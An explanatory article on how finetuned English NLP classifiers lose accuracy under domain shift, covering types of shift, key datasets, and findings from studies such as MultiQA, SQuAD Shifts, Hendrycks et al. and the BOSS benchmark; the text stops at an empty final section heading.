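# Why finetuned language classifiers lose accuracy in unseen domains: the evidence from English NLP

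## What does it mean to test a finetuned classifier on an unseen domain?

Text classification means giving a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a product review, or toxic or non-toxic for a comment under a news story. Since 2018, a common way to build a classifier has been to finetune a language model, which means taking a model trained on a large body of general text and training it further on labelled examples of one task. A finetuned classifier usually does well on new examples from the same source as its training data, but it often makes more mistakes on text from other sources. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, have spent years measuring this loss of accuracy and arguing about its causes. Both the measurements and the explanations depend on what counts as a different source.

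### From language model to classifier

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained one in two stages. The first stage, pretraining, needs no labels. They took English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a corpus of books (800 million words), picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaced most of those with a blank marker, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The trained network turns any text into a list of vectors, one per token, which contain much information about how each word is used in its context.

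Nothing in those vectors is yet a verdict on a blender. To get one, Devlin and colleagues put a special token at the start of every input and use the network's final vector for that token, C, as a summary of the whole text. C holds H numbers, 768 in the smaller version of BERT. On top of it sits a classifier head: a matrix W of new weights, with one row of H numbers for each of the K labels. Multiplying C by W gives K scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

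p(y | x) = softmax(C Wᵀ)

With two labels, the classification head has 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million in the pretrained network. The head starts from random values, as *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) points out, so its predictions are useless at first. Finetuning runs labelled examples through the network in small batches and adjusts all the weights, both pretrained and new, to reduce the loss, −log p(correct label | text), averaged over the training examples. Finetuning can therefore change how the network represents text, but the loss does not measure errors on text from any other source.

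Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, replace the new head with the model's own word predictions. For restaurant reviews, one of their patterns appends "All in all, it was ___." to the text. A verbalizer maps each label to a word, from "terrible" for one star and "bad" for two up to "great" for five. Each label's score is the model's score for its word in the blank. Softmax turns the five scores into probabilities, and training uses the same kind of loss as before. This method is called pattern-based finetuning and is mainly used when labelled examples are scarce. It still changes the model's weights, whereas in-context learning leaves them unchanged and relies on a few labelled examples that the user puts in the prompt.

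### One classifier, two tests

Suppose a shop wants to classify reviews of kitchen appliances as positive or negative. It collects 10,000 reviews, leaving out any with three stars, and labels those with four or five stars positive and those with one or two negative. "Blends frozen fruit without stalling and the jug is easy to clean" is labeled positive, and "Motor burned out in the second week and the seller won't refund me" is labeled negative. The shop's engineer shuffles the reviews, finetunes a pretrained model on 8,000 of them, uses 1,000 to choose settings such as the learning rate, and holds back the last 1,000 for testing.

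The first test uses the 1,000 reviews held out of training, so the classifier cannot label them correctly just by memorizing the training reviews. For example, "Solid kettle, boils fast, lid feels a bit cheap" is new to the classifier. The test is still in-distribution (ID) because its reviews come from the same shop and the same sort of customer as the training reviews, and use the same star ratings. Accuracy is the share of the 1,000 reviews that the classifier labels correctly.

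For the second test, which is out-of-distribution (OOD), the engineer gathers tweets about kitchen appliances and pays people to label them. One reads "new blender sounds like a jet taking off. smoothies every day now tho". Another reads "love paying 90 quid for a paperweight". The classifier's weights stay frozen, and the engineer can't use the labelled tweets to train it or choose its settings. If the engineer picked the learning rate by its accuracy on tweets, the domain would no longer be unseen. Subtracting the OOD accuracy from the ID accuracy gives the source drop. Comparing the OOD accuracy with that of a classifier trained on tweets gives the target drop.

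The two tests differ in more than topic and spelling. The word "love" now appears in a complaint. The review labels come from the star ratings that reviewers gave, while strangers labeled the tweets. The classes may not match either. *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Quantized LLMs* (2024) describes SemEval, a Twitter sentiment dataset with three classes. A classifier with two outputs can't predict a third class, so the experimenter has to discard a class or retrain. These decisions affect the reported accuracy, even though they look clerical.

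"In-distribution" here refers only to the finetuning data, not the pretraining data, as *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) makes explicit. Tweets are therefore OOD for the appliance classifier even if the underlying language model was pretrained on millions of them.

### What can change between domains

In ordinary usage a domain is a body of text with a common topic, genre, medium or origin. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, concede that the word has no settled definition and then give it a formal one. A domain D is a joint distribution P_D(X,Y), where X is the text and Y the label; it fixes how probable every pairing of a text with a label is. Moving from a source domain S, which supplies the training data, to a target domain T is a domain shift whenever

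P_S(X,Y) ≠ P_T(X,Y).

This definition is broad, since any difference satisfies it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, start from the same inequality but then describe an OOD sample more strictly, as one from a distribution with vocabulary or language outside the range of the expected text. Many tweets about blenders would not meet that standard, because a customer could have typed the same words into a review form. The broad definition fits the experiments better, because researchers train on one dataset and test on another, and rarely show that the two have no text in common.

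The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). In each of the standard kinds of shift, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) compares, one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of texts differs between the source and target domains, P_S(X) ≠ P_T(X), but the relation of label to text, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, "The lid leaks" is a complaint in any review, but it is common in reviews of blenders and almost never appears in reviews of novels.

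In label shift, the proportions of the labels change, P_S(Y) ≠ P_T(Y), but the distribution of texts within each label, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, after a company ships a faulty batch, complaints such as "It broke in a week" might grow from a fifth of all reviews to half, while the wording of complaints stays much the same.

In concept shift, the same text has different labels in the source and target domains, so P_S(Y|X) ≠ P_T(Y|X). The example in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) is "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara.

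Label shift can change the most likely label for a text even when people use words the same way as before. Suppose the remark "Well, it's a blender" makes up 2% of negative reviews and 1% of positive ones. If a fifth of all reviews are negative, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a review with this text is negative as (0.02 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8), or one third. If half of all reviews are negative, the probability is two thirds, so the best guess changes from positive to negative.

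The distinctions matter because each kind of shift sets a different limit on what a classifier could achieve. Under pure covariate shift, a classifier that had P(Y|X) right for every possible text would remain the best possible one in the target domain. Real classifiers estimate P(Y|X) from a finite sample, and the estimate is likely to be least reliable for kinds of text that are rare in that sample. Under concept shift, no classifier that receives only the text can be right in both domains. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* describes adding a domain tag to the input, so that "mascara: it doesn't run" and "software: it doesn't run" become two different texts.

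Terminology varies. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses "label shift" for a change in P(Y|X), defined above as concept shift, while *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses it for a change in the proportions of the labels.

Real changes of domain mix all of this, as the tweets did. Researchers usually treat a change of domain as covariate shift as long as the task keeps its name. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* follows this convention, while acknowledging that a new domain may also alter P(Y|X). The convention is useful, but it hides the possibility that part of a measured loss comes from two groups of annotators applying different standards, a difference that a classifier could not anticipate however skilled it was with language.

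### Tasks, datasets and two kinds of test

Besides sentiment, four tasks recur in this research. In natural language inference (NLI), the classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the premise "A woman is repairing a bicycle in her garage" entails "Someone is fixing a bike", contradicts "The garage is empty" and leaves open "The woman owns a bicycle shop". In toxicity detection, the classifier sorts comments into toxic and non-toxic. In paraphrase identification, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. In extractive question answering, the model reads a question and a passage and picks out the stretch of the passage that answers the question. This last task uses nearly the same machinery as classification. Devlin and colleagues replace the head with two new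 vectors, one to score every token as the possible start of the answer and one to score it as the end.

The move from reviews to tweets is a natural shift, since the difference comes from where people were writing. A challenge set, by contrast, is designed to expose a suspected weakness. For example, the premise "The judge behind the lawyer laughed" contains every word of the hypothesis "The lawyer laughed", in the same order, but does not entail it. A researcher who suspects that NLI classifiers treat shared words as proof of entailment can fill a template with hundreds of such pairs. Shared words would then be a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Other challenge sets come from handwritten examples or from adversarial collection, in which writers try to fool a particular model.

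*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* describes a category between naturally occurring and generated shifts, in which researchers split a natural corpus by an artificial criterion, for instance by training on short sentences and testing on long ones.

Calderon and colleagues use only natural domains. They divide Amazon reviews by product, NLI pairs by genre and Wikipedia questions by subject, and each part has enough labelled data to serve as source or target. BOSS, a 2023 benchmark that many later papers reuse, combines natural domains with challenge sets. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it pairs one ID dataset with three OOD datasets for each of five tasks, and that the OOD datasets include DynaSent, a sentiment set built with adversarial methods. An average over such a collection is hard to interpret because accuracy on tweets estimates how a classifier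 will do on similar tweets, while accuracy on a challenge set indicates whether the classifier has a particular weakness, but not how often ordinary text would trigger it.

The main English datasets are these.

| Dataset | Year | Task | Source of the text | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2007 and later | Sentiment | Customers' product reviews | Training and ID tests; product categories as domains |
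| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | 2013 | Sentiment | Sentences from film reviews | Training, or a target for models trained on other text |
| SNLI (Stanford NLI) | 2015 | NLI | Photo captions, with hypotheses by crowdworkers | Training and ID tests |
| MNLI (Multi-Genre NLI) | 2018 | NLI | Fiction, government documents, telephone calls and other genres | Training and ID tests; genres as domains |
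| ANLI (Adversarial NLI) | 2020 | NLI | Hypotheses written to fool a model | Challenge set |
| HANS | 2019 | NLI | Sentences generated from templates | Challenge set for shortcuts based on shared words and syntax |
| PAWS | 2019 | Paraphrase | Sentence pairs with many words in common, often reordered | Challenge set |
| Civil Comments | 2019 | Toxicity | Public comments from the Civil Comments platform | Training and ID tests |
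| SQuAD | 2016 | Extractive question answering | Wikipedia passages, with questions by crowdworkers | Training and ID tests; subjects as domains |

Whether a dataset in the table is out-of-distribution depends on what data the classifier was finetuned on. For example, SST is out-of-distribution for a classifier finetuned on Amazon reviews, but not for one finetuned on SST.

### Labelling unfamiliar text and noticing it

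In all these tests, the experimenter knows which texts come from the target domain. In deployment, texts arrive without that information, and a separate line of research tries to recover it automatically. Both problems are described as out-of-distribution (OOD), but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, treats them separately. OOD generalisation means labelling unfamiliar text correctly. OOD detection, as *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) defines it, means deciding whether a text comes from the training distribution. A detector outputs only "in" or "out", so it can be correct about every tweet without determining whether any of them is a complaint.

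An out-of-distribution detector scores each text and compares the score with a threshold, which Uppaal and colleagues set so that about 95% of in-distribution (ID) text passes. One common score is the classifier's confidence, the largest of its softmax probabilities. Another is how predictable the text is to a language model trained on ID text.

Whether a classifier should label an unfamiliar text or decline it depends on how the text differs from the training data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* distinguishes two kinds of difference. The first is a change in background, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is given book reviews, in which "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise. The second is a class that the training data lacked, as when a system that books flights receives a request for meal vouchers. The system should decline that request because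 none of its labels is correct. The book review does have a correct label, and a classifier that assigns it with high confidence is working correctly, even though a detector that relies on low confidence will then miss the change of domain.

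## How did English-language studies establish the drop?

### Product reviews before BERT

Evidence of the drop is older than finetuned language models. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, collected Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances and treated each product type as a domain. Each domain had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative labelled reviews, plus a few thousand unlabelled ones. Because the classes are equally common in all four domains, label shift cannot explain a lower score on a new product type.

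Differences in vocabulary can lower a classifier's accuracy in a new domain. People praise a novel as "well-written" and a radio as "reliable", and a classifier trained on book reviews may have learned nothing useful about "reliable". To address this, Blitzer and colleagues adapted structural correspondence learning. The method starts from pivots, which are words such as "good" and "terrible" that express the same sentiment in both domains. For each pivot, it trains a small classifier to predict from the other words in a review whether the pivot appears there, which requires no sentiment labels. If "well-written" and "reliable" both predict "good", the sentiment classifier can treat them alike. Blitzer and colleagues report that the method cut the error due to changing domains by 46% compared with a supervised baseline.

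That figure comes from domain adaptation, in which the researcher has text from the target domain but no labels for it. Most later studies also withheld the target text, which is closer to deploying a classifier without knowing what people will type into it.

### From one NLI dataset to another

By 2018 the best NLI models scored about 90% on SNLI. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) examined whether such scores would carry over to another dataset for the same task. They trained six models on SNLI (550,152 pairs), MNLI (392,702 pairs) or both, then tested them on those two datasets and on SICK, which has 9,840 pairs generated automatically from photo captions and video descriptions.

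The table shows the accuracy of three of the models. The BiLSTM is a network that processes each sentence word by word in both directions. ESIM + ELMo compares the two sentences directly and uses ELMo, a pretrained language model that predates BERT.

| Trained on | Tested on | BiLSTM | ESIM + ELMo | BERT Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 86.1% | 88.6% | 90.4% |
| SNLI | MNLI | 55.7% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
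| SNLI | SICK | 54.5% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| MNLI | MNLI | 73.1% | 80.2% | 84.0% |
| MNLI | SNLI | 63.8% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| MNLI | SICK | 54.1% | 51.4% | 55.0% |

The average source drop was 24.9 points across all models and transfers. BERT had the smallest average drop, 22.5 points, so pretraining helped overall, but it did little to reduce the drop in the worst cases.

Measured by the target drop, which compares two models on the same test, BERT loses about as much accuracy transferring from SNLI to MNLI as it does in the other direction. On SNLI, the BERT model trained on MNLI scores 10.0 points below the one trained on SNLI. On MNLI, the model trained on SNLI scores 8.5 points below the one trained on MNLI. The corresponding target drops for the BiLSTM are 22.3 and 17.4 points, roughly twice as large. Direction seems to matter much more when one model's scores are compared across the two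 tests, because BERT loses 14.9 points going from SNLI to MNLI and only 3.6 going the other way. However, SNLI consists of simple captions and appears to be the easier test, since every model in the table that trains and tests on one dataset scores higher on SNLI than on MNLI.

The results on SICK point to a different cause, the way the sentence pairs were produced. SNLI and SICK both draw on photo captions, so their topics and style are similar, but their sentence pairs were produced differently. SNLI and MNLI use different kinds of text, but crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both under nearly the same instructions. Models trained on SNLI do worse on SICK than on MNLI, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliar text were the main problem. Adding MNLI to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on SICK only from 56.9% to 59.1%.

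Talman and Chatzikyriakidis read a small sample of the errors and found that SICK appeared to use a narrower notion of contradiction, closer to the one in logic. If so, part of the loss would be concept shift, since the same pair of sentences would deserve different labels in the two datasets. They also suggested that SNLI and MNLI might contain different annotation artifacts, accidental traces of how crowdworkers wrote the examples.

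### Ten datasets, then eighteen

Reading comprehension, here meaning extractive question answering, gave researchers more datasets to pair for training and testing. Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MultiQA*, used ten, with texts from Wikipedia, CNN articles or web search snippets. The questions came from crowdworkers, quiz shows, search queries or databases. To keep training size equal, they trained each model on 75,000 examples from one large dataset, then tested it on the other datasets without further training. They measured exact match, the percentage of questions for which the model picks exactly the reference answer.

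For each test, they compared a model trained on data from the same dataset with the best model trained on another one. The second model scored 31.5% lower on average, in relative terms. On SQuAD, for example, BERT scored 78.0 when trained on SQuAD and 60.4 when trained on questions about CNN articles, the best of the other datasets, which is 23% lower. Both models answered the same questions, so the difficulty of the test cannot explain the difference.

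The losses varied with how closely the two datasets matched. Moving between two sets of trivia questions about web snippets lowered the score only from 60.7 to 53.2. On WikiHop, whose questions are database entries such as an entity and a relation, BERT scored 52.9 when trained on WikiHop and at most 12.6 when trained on any other single dataset. Talmor and Berant attribute poor transfer to differences in the language of the text, the language of the question and the kind of reasoning required, and found that losses grew as these differences accumulated. In one case, BERT did better after training on a different dataset. It scored 35.4 on a set of web queries after training on 75,000 trivia questions, but 30.8 after training on the web queries themselves, which had only 1,300 training examples.

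They ran the same tests on DocQA, an older model that represents each word by a fixed vector. On SQuAD, DocQA scored 26.1 points lower when trained on the CNN questions than when trained on SQuAD, while BERT scored 17.6 points lower. BERT had almost no advantage on web snippets. When trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on the other, DocQA scored 38.5 and BERT scored 39.2. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which was also part of BERT's pretraining text, so pretraining may help most on domains that resemble the pretraining data.

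More varied training data helped too. When Talmor and Berant mixed five datasets and increased the total from 37,000 examples to 375,000, scores on five unseen datasets rose by an average of 26%. Much of that average comes from DROP, where exact match rose from 6.3 to 11.3. The average gain on the other four was 13%.

Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, ran this kind of test as a competition. Ten teams trained systems on six English datasets, and the organisers evaluated them on twelve others. The teams could see development examples from six of the twelve but were not told what the other six were. The main score was F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the reference answer.

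The organisers' BERT Large system averaged 76.3 on the six training datasets and 61.8 on the twelve unseen ones. The winning system, from Baidu, combined two newer pretrained models and averaged 84.1 and 72.5. The newer models raised both scores, but the average on unseen datasets was still 11.6 points lower.

These gaps reflect both unfamiliarity and difficulty. BERT Large scored 66.1 on the six secret datasets but only 57.4 on the six that teams could inspect, probably because the secret ones had easier questions. To separate the two factors, Fisch and colleagues finetuned BERT Large a little further on about 700 to 2,900 development examples from each of the six inspectable datasets. They reasoned that if a few examples repaired the loss, the problem was a lack of variety in the original training data rather than a deeper inability to generalise. The extra training raised the average by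 4.6 points, but on five of the six datasets the model still scored below the winning system, which had not trained on those examples.

### Changing only the passages

Question answering datasets usually differ in question wording, annotation interface and crowdworkers as well as in text, so a drop in accuracy between them may not come from the text alone. Even people score about 10 F1 points differently on SQuAD and on the CNN dataset. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) raised this problem in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. To address it, they repeated SQuAD's construction process four times, changing the source of the passages and as little else as possible.

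The passages came from Wikipedia, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Crowdworkers wrote questions and answers using the original interface and instructions, for the same hourly pay adjusted for inflation. The researchers matched the lengths of the passages to those in SQuAD. Each new test set had about 8,000 to 10,000 questions. The researchers then ran more than 100 models that other teams had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard, without retraining them.

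The new Wikipedia set served as a control. F1 scores on it differed from those on the original test by an average of 1.5 points, so the small unavoidable changes in procedure had little effect. This small difference also ruled out the possibility that years of competition had tuned the models to the original test's questions. On the other sources, F1 fell by an average of 3.8 points for the New York Times, 14.0 for Reddit and 17.4 for Amazon reviews.

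To check that the new questions were answerable, the researchers answered about 1,000 from each set themselves, after practising on 500 training examples. Their scores fell by 0.1 points on the New York Times, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. They scored 92.1 on the Amazon questions, compared with 80.8 for BERT Large. The researchers were graduate students and postdocs, who are not typical readers, but their scores show that the passages contained the information needed.

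Miller and colleagues also looked for ways the new questions might be harder for a model. About a fifth of the sampled Reddit and Amazon questions required general knowledge to connect the wording of the question to the wording of the passage, compared with 8.3% in SQuAD. But reweighting the SQuAD results to match the new mix of reasoning types explained almost none of the drop, and reweighting by answer type or sentence structure explained only a small fraction. It remained unclear why scores fell so little on newspaper prose and so much on product reviews.

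The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a change of text alone can lower scores. Its results also match the earlier findings on the benefit of pretraining. A version of BiDAF, which predates BERT, lost 21.0 points between SQuAD and the Amazon questions (77.2 to 56.2), while BERT Large lost 11.9.

### How much did pretraining help?

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) focused on that benefit in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. The transformer is the network design that BERT and its successors share. The researchers compared five pretrained transformers with older models that either counted words or used fixed word vectors learned from large bodies of text (word2vec or GloVe).

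They built natural shifts from seven datasets. For sentiment, they trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, then did the reverse. SST-2 is a two-class version of SST containing short verdicts from professional film critics, while IMDb has full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. They divided Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine and Amazon reviews by product category. For NLI, they trained on the telephone conversations in MNLI and tested on its letters and face-to-face conversations. For reading comprehension, they trained on articles from either CNN or the Daily Mail and tested on articles from the other. The last dataset, STS-B, contains pairs of sentences rated for how similar they are in meaning, taken from headlines, other news text, photo captions and video captions.

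The table gives scores for some of these shifts, with the source domain listed before the target. For sentence similarity, the score is the correlation between the model's and people's ratings, multiplied by 100. The LSTM is an older network that processes text word by word, here using word2vec vectors. RoBERTa is a successor to BERT, pretrained on more text.

| Shift | LSTM | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
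|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 to IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| IMDb to SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| American to Chinese restaurants | 88.0 → 87.2 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 91.0 → 90.6 | 93.0 → 90.8 |
| Photo captions to video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines to other news text | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |

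How much pretraining helps depends heavily on the shift. When models trained on IMDb were tested on SST-2, the LSTM lost about 26 points and BERT Base about 4. On sentence similarity, the older models often failed badly, and the LSTM's ratings of the news pairs had no useful relation to people's ratings. Pretrained models also had trouble with those pairs, and even RoBERTa lost nearly 16 points. On restaurant reviews, hardly any model lost much, so there was little for pretraining to improve. Some older models also did well under a shift. When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words, lost 3.8 points with GloVe vectors, slightly less than BERT Base.

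Several domain shifts barely affected the pretrained models. BERT Base scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. When finetuned on one category of Amazon clothing reviews, it did well on closely related categories, but it did worse when finetuned on baby clothing reviews and tested on music reviews.

The results on news articles suggest that a drop from source-domain accuracy is not always caused by the change of domain. Three of the four BERT-family models lost accuracy when transferred from CNN to the Daily Mail, and the same three gained accuracy in the opposite direction. The simplest explanation is that the CNN questions are easier.

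Size did little to reduce the drop. BERT Large usually scored higher than BERT Base in the source domain but lost about as much or more accuracy in the target domain. Going from SST-2 to IMDb, it lost 5.3 points and BERT Base lost 4.4, though BERT Large was still slightly more accurate on IMDb. On the news pairs, it was less accurate than BERT Base in the target domain. Hendrycks and colleagues also found no benefit from size in ALBERT, a family of models related to BERT. Compression could make the drop larger. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, lost 10.2 points going from CNN to the Daily Mail, where BERT Base lost 6.6.

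The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that pretraining data affects the drop. RoBERTa usually had the smallest drop, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to its larger and more diverse pretraining data. They call this one of the largest differences between RoBERTa and BERT Large, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of data. A clean test would pretrain the same network in the same way on two different collections of text. The amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because GloVe learned its vectors from about 840 billion tokens and BERT learned from about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict missing parts of its own input may also help, but they leave this for future work.

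RoBERTa's advantage did not extend to detecting unfamiliar text. The researchers used each SST-2 classifier's confidence to pick out text from five other sources, and set the threshold so that it caught 95% of that text. On average, RoBERTa then wrongly flagged 43.0% of ordinary SST-2 examples as unfamiliar, compared with 30.5% for BERT Large and between 63% and 92% for the older models.

*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models on partly noisy data and found that the pretrained transformers had less robust representations than the older models. Noise is a different problem from a new genre or topic, so this does not overturn the 2020 results, but it counts against calling pretrained models robust without saying what they are robust to.

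### Shifts that cost little, and users whom averages hide

Researchers who study the drop tend to pick cases in which it is large. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) acknowledge doing this in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, from hospital slides to satellite images. They included only datasets in which the shift caused a large loss of performance. They also tested shifts between product categories and time periods in Amazon reviews, and between users and time periods in Yelp reviews, but left out the many that caused only modest drops. These modest drops fit what Hendrycks and colleagues saw with cuisines and related kinds of clothing.

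Koh and colleagues finetuned DistilBERT on the two of the ten datasets that involve classifying ordinary English text. In the Amazon dataset, the model predicts the star rating of a review, from one to five, and is tested on reviewers who do not appear in the training data. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but for the tenth of reviewers whose reviews the model classified least accurately, it was 53.8% or lower.

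Koh and colleagues found similar differences in accuracy between reviewers whether or not the model had seen those reviewers in training, so the difference of 18.1 points does not by itself show that new reviewers lower accuracy. Some people's reviews are harder to rate than others', and a model can be less accurate on them without any change of domain.

The benchmark's version of Civil Comments has a similar design, with test comments from articles that the training data did not cover. Average accuracy was 92.2%. Koh and colleagues also measured accuracy on comments that mention one of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim, female or Black, separately for toxic and non-toxic comments in each group. The lowest accuracy was 56.0%. All the groups occur in the training data, some of them rarely, so the difference of 36.2 points is a failure on a subpopulation within a familiar source.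 A good average on familiar data can conceal this failure, just as it can conceal the drop in an unseen domain.

### Why the evidence is in English

All these studies used English text. Fisch and colleagues required this in their competition. Koh and colleagues give a practical reason: other languages typically have fewer and smaller datasets for training and testing. This shortage is especially serious for research on transfer, because a transfer experiment needs at least two labelled datasets for the same task, and measuring the target drop requires a target dataset large enough to train on. In English, SNLI and MNLI together had more than 940,000 training pairs, and Fisch and colleagues found eighteen question answering datasets to convert to a single format.

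Keeping to one language also makes the results easier to interpret. If a classifier finetuned on English reviews does badly on German tweets, the cause may be the change of language or the change from reviews to tweets, and the score alone doesn't show which. When both datasets are in English, the remaining differences are in topic, genre, and who wrote and labelled the text. Miller and colleagues reduced these differences further by keeping the annotation procedure the same.

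Even when a study uses only English, though, its domains can differ in how well pretraining prepared the model for them, just as languages can. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, and Talmor and Berant found that it helped much less on web snippets than on Wikipedia text.

These experiments cannot show how large the drop is in other languages, such as Finnish or Swahili, or which shifts are harmless there. If broad pretraining made the drop smaller in English, the drop may well be larger in languages with less text to pretrain on, but that is a guess from English results. BERT handled the shift from telephone calls to letters well in English, but this is little evidence that it would do so in a language whose formal writing and everyday speech differ more.

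Multilingual models may also perform poorly on languages with few training examples. Koh and colleagues describe this as a subpopulation shift, because such a language is a minority group within the training data. English also has minority groups. Speech recognition systems make more errors for Black speakers than for White speakers, and more for speakers of some dialects. But the studies of written text from 2018 to 2020 split their data by product, cuisine, genre or publisher, not by dialect.

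## How large is the drop, and how much of it comes from a harder test?

Two benchmarks from 2023 give very different estimates of the drop, although both use models finetuned on Amazon reviews and on MNLI. In BOSS, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews lost an average of 33 points on three other sentiment datasets. In Calderon and colleagues' benchmark, the best sentiment classifiers lost an average of two or three points. The finetuned models in both benchmarks date from 2019 to 2021 and are similar in size, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests.

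### How BOSS chose its tests

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built the BOSS benchmark because they thought earlier tests were too easy to measure progress. When they finetuned T5-large, a pretrained transformer with 737 million weights, to label Amazon reviews as negative, neutral or positive, it scored 90.94% on held-out Amazon reviews and 92.69% on IMDb film reviews. A researcher who tested only on IMDb would find no drop, and so could not tell whether a new training method reduces drops in accuracy.

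For each task, Yuan and colleagues picked a large, varied dataset to train on. They then looked for test datasets from other sources and used SimCSE, a model that scores how close two texts are in meaning, to exclude those that resembled the training data or each other. Finally, they ran the finetuned model on the candidates and favoured those on which it scored poorly. For sentiment, they kept DynaSent (where the model scored 47.38%), SemEval's tweets (49.90%) and SST (75.16%). Random guessing among three equally common labels would score about 33%.

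The table gives the scores for three other tasks, including the candidates that Yuan and colleagues rejected. Scores are accuracy, except for question answering, where they are F1.

| Task | Trained on | Kept for BOSS | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Civil Comments, 87.2 | AdvCivil 57.5, Implicit Hate 63.8, ToxiGen 68.8 | AbuseAnalyzer 74.4, HSOL 76.0, Hate Speech 80.4, OLID 85.0 |
| NLI | MNLI, 89.4 | ANLI 36.2, ContractNLI 37.1, WANLI 63.3 | CB 63.4, DocNLI 75.7, BioNLI 77.6, SNLI 87.3 |
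| Question answering | SQuAD, 93.1 | SearchQA 37.5, AdvQA 51.2, NewsQA 63.8 | Natural Questions 64.5, TriviaQA 73.2, HotpotQA 74.1, SQuAD Shifts 89.0 |

In each of the three tasks, the three datasets in BOSS are the ones with the lowest scores. The average loss on them is 24 points for toxicity, 44 for NLI and 42 for question answering, compared with 8, 13 and 18 on the rejected datasets.

Besides low model scores, Yuan and colleagues looked for datasets that differed from the training dataset. They excluded CB because it resembled MNLI too closely, and Natural Questions because it resembled SQuAD. But their exceptions to this rule favoured hard datasets. On SimCSE's scale, where identical datasets score 100, AdvQA scores 96 against SQuAD and AdvCivil scores 95 against Civil Comments. Yuan and colleagues kept both because people had built them from the training dataset to defeat models. They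 kept WANLI, which scores 85 against MNLI, for a similar reason, but excluded SNLI as too similar at 47.

The candidates that Yuan and colleagues dropped included SQuAD Shifts, which they considered the least challenging. The T5 model lost only 4.1 F1 points on it. Miller and colleagues had built its four test sets by repeating SQuAD's construction with new passages, and it is among the cleanest tests of a natural shift in English.

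*Robustness in Large Language Models* presents BOSS as a test of natural shifts that models encounter in the real world. That description fits the tweets, the news articles and ContractNLI, whose premises are legal contracts nearly ninety times as long as MNLI's premises. But it doesn't describe AdvCivil well, because Yuan and colleagues made that dataset by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments.

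Yuan and colleagues attribute the same scores to T5-large when they select datasets and to the smaller T5-base in a later comparison, so it is unclear which model produced them. They also give a second set of toxicity scores for plain finetuning, with 88.6% on Civil Comments and between 50.7% and 65.7% on the other three datasets. These discrepancies matter little because the losses are so large. A bigger model did not remove the losses either. T5-3B, with about three billion weights, scored 51.1% on DynaSent, 50.9% on SemEval and 46.0% on ANLI after finetuning on the full training sets.

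A benchmark can also find a drop without selecting for failure. *GLUE-X* (2022) tests 21 pretrained models on eight tasks, using 15 public datasets as unseen data, and reports significant losses from in-distribution accuracy in every setting. Yuan and colleagues object that its makers picked datasets mainly for their popularity. For NLI, models trained on MNLI are tested on SNLI, SICK and a second portion of MNLI. The T5 model lost only about two points going from MNLI to SNLI, and Yuan and colleagues left the second portion of MNLI out of their own tests because it was too similar to the first. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that models do badly on SICK, partly because the dataset appears to define contradiction differently. The losses that *GLUE-X* reports can therefore differ widely in size and cause.

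### Source drop and target drop

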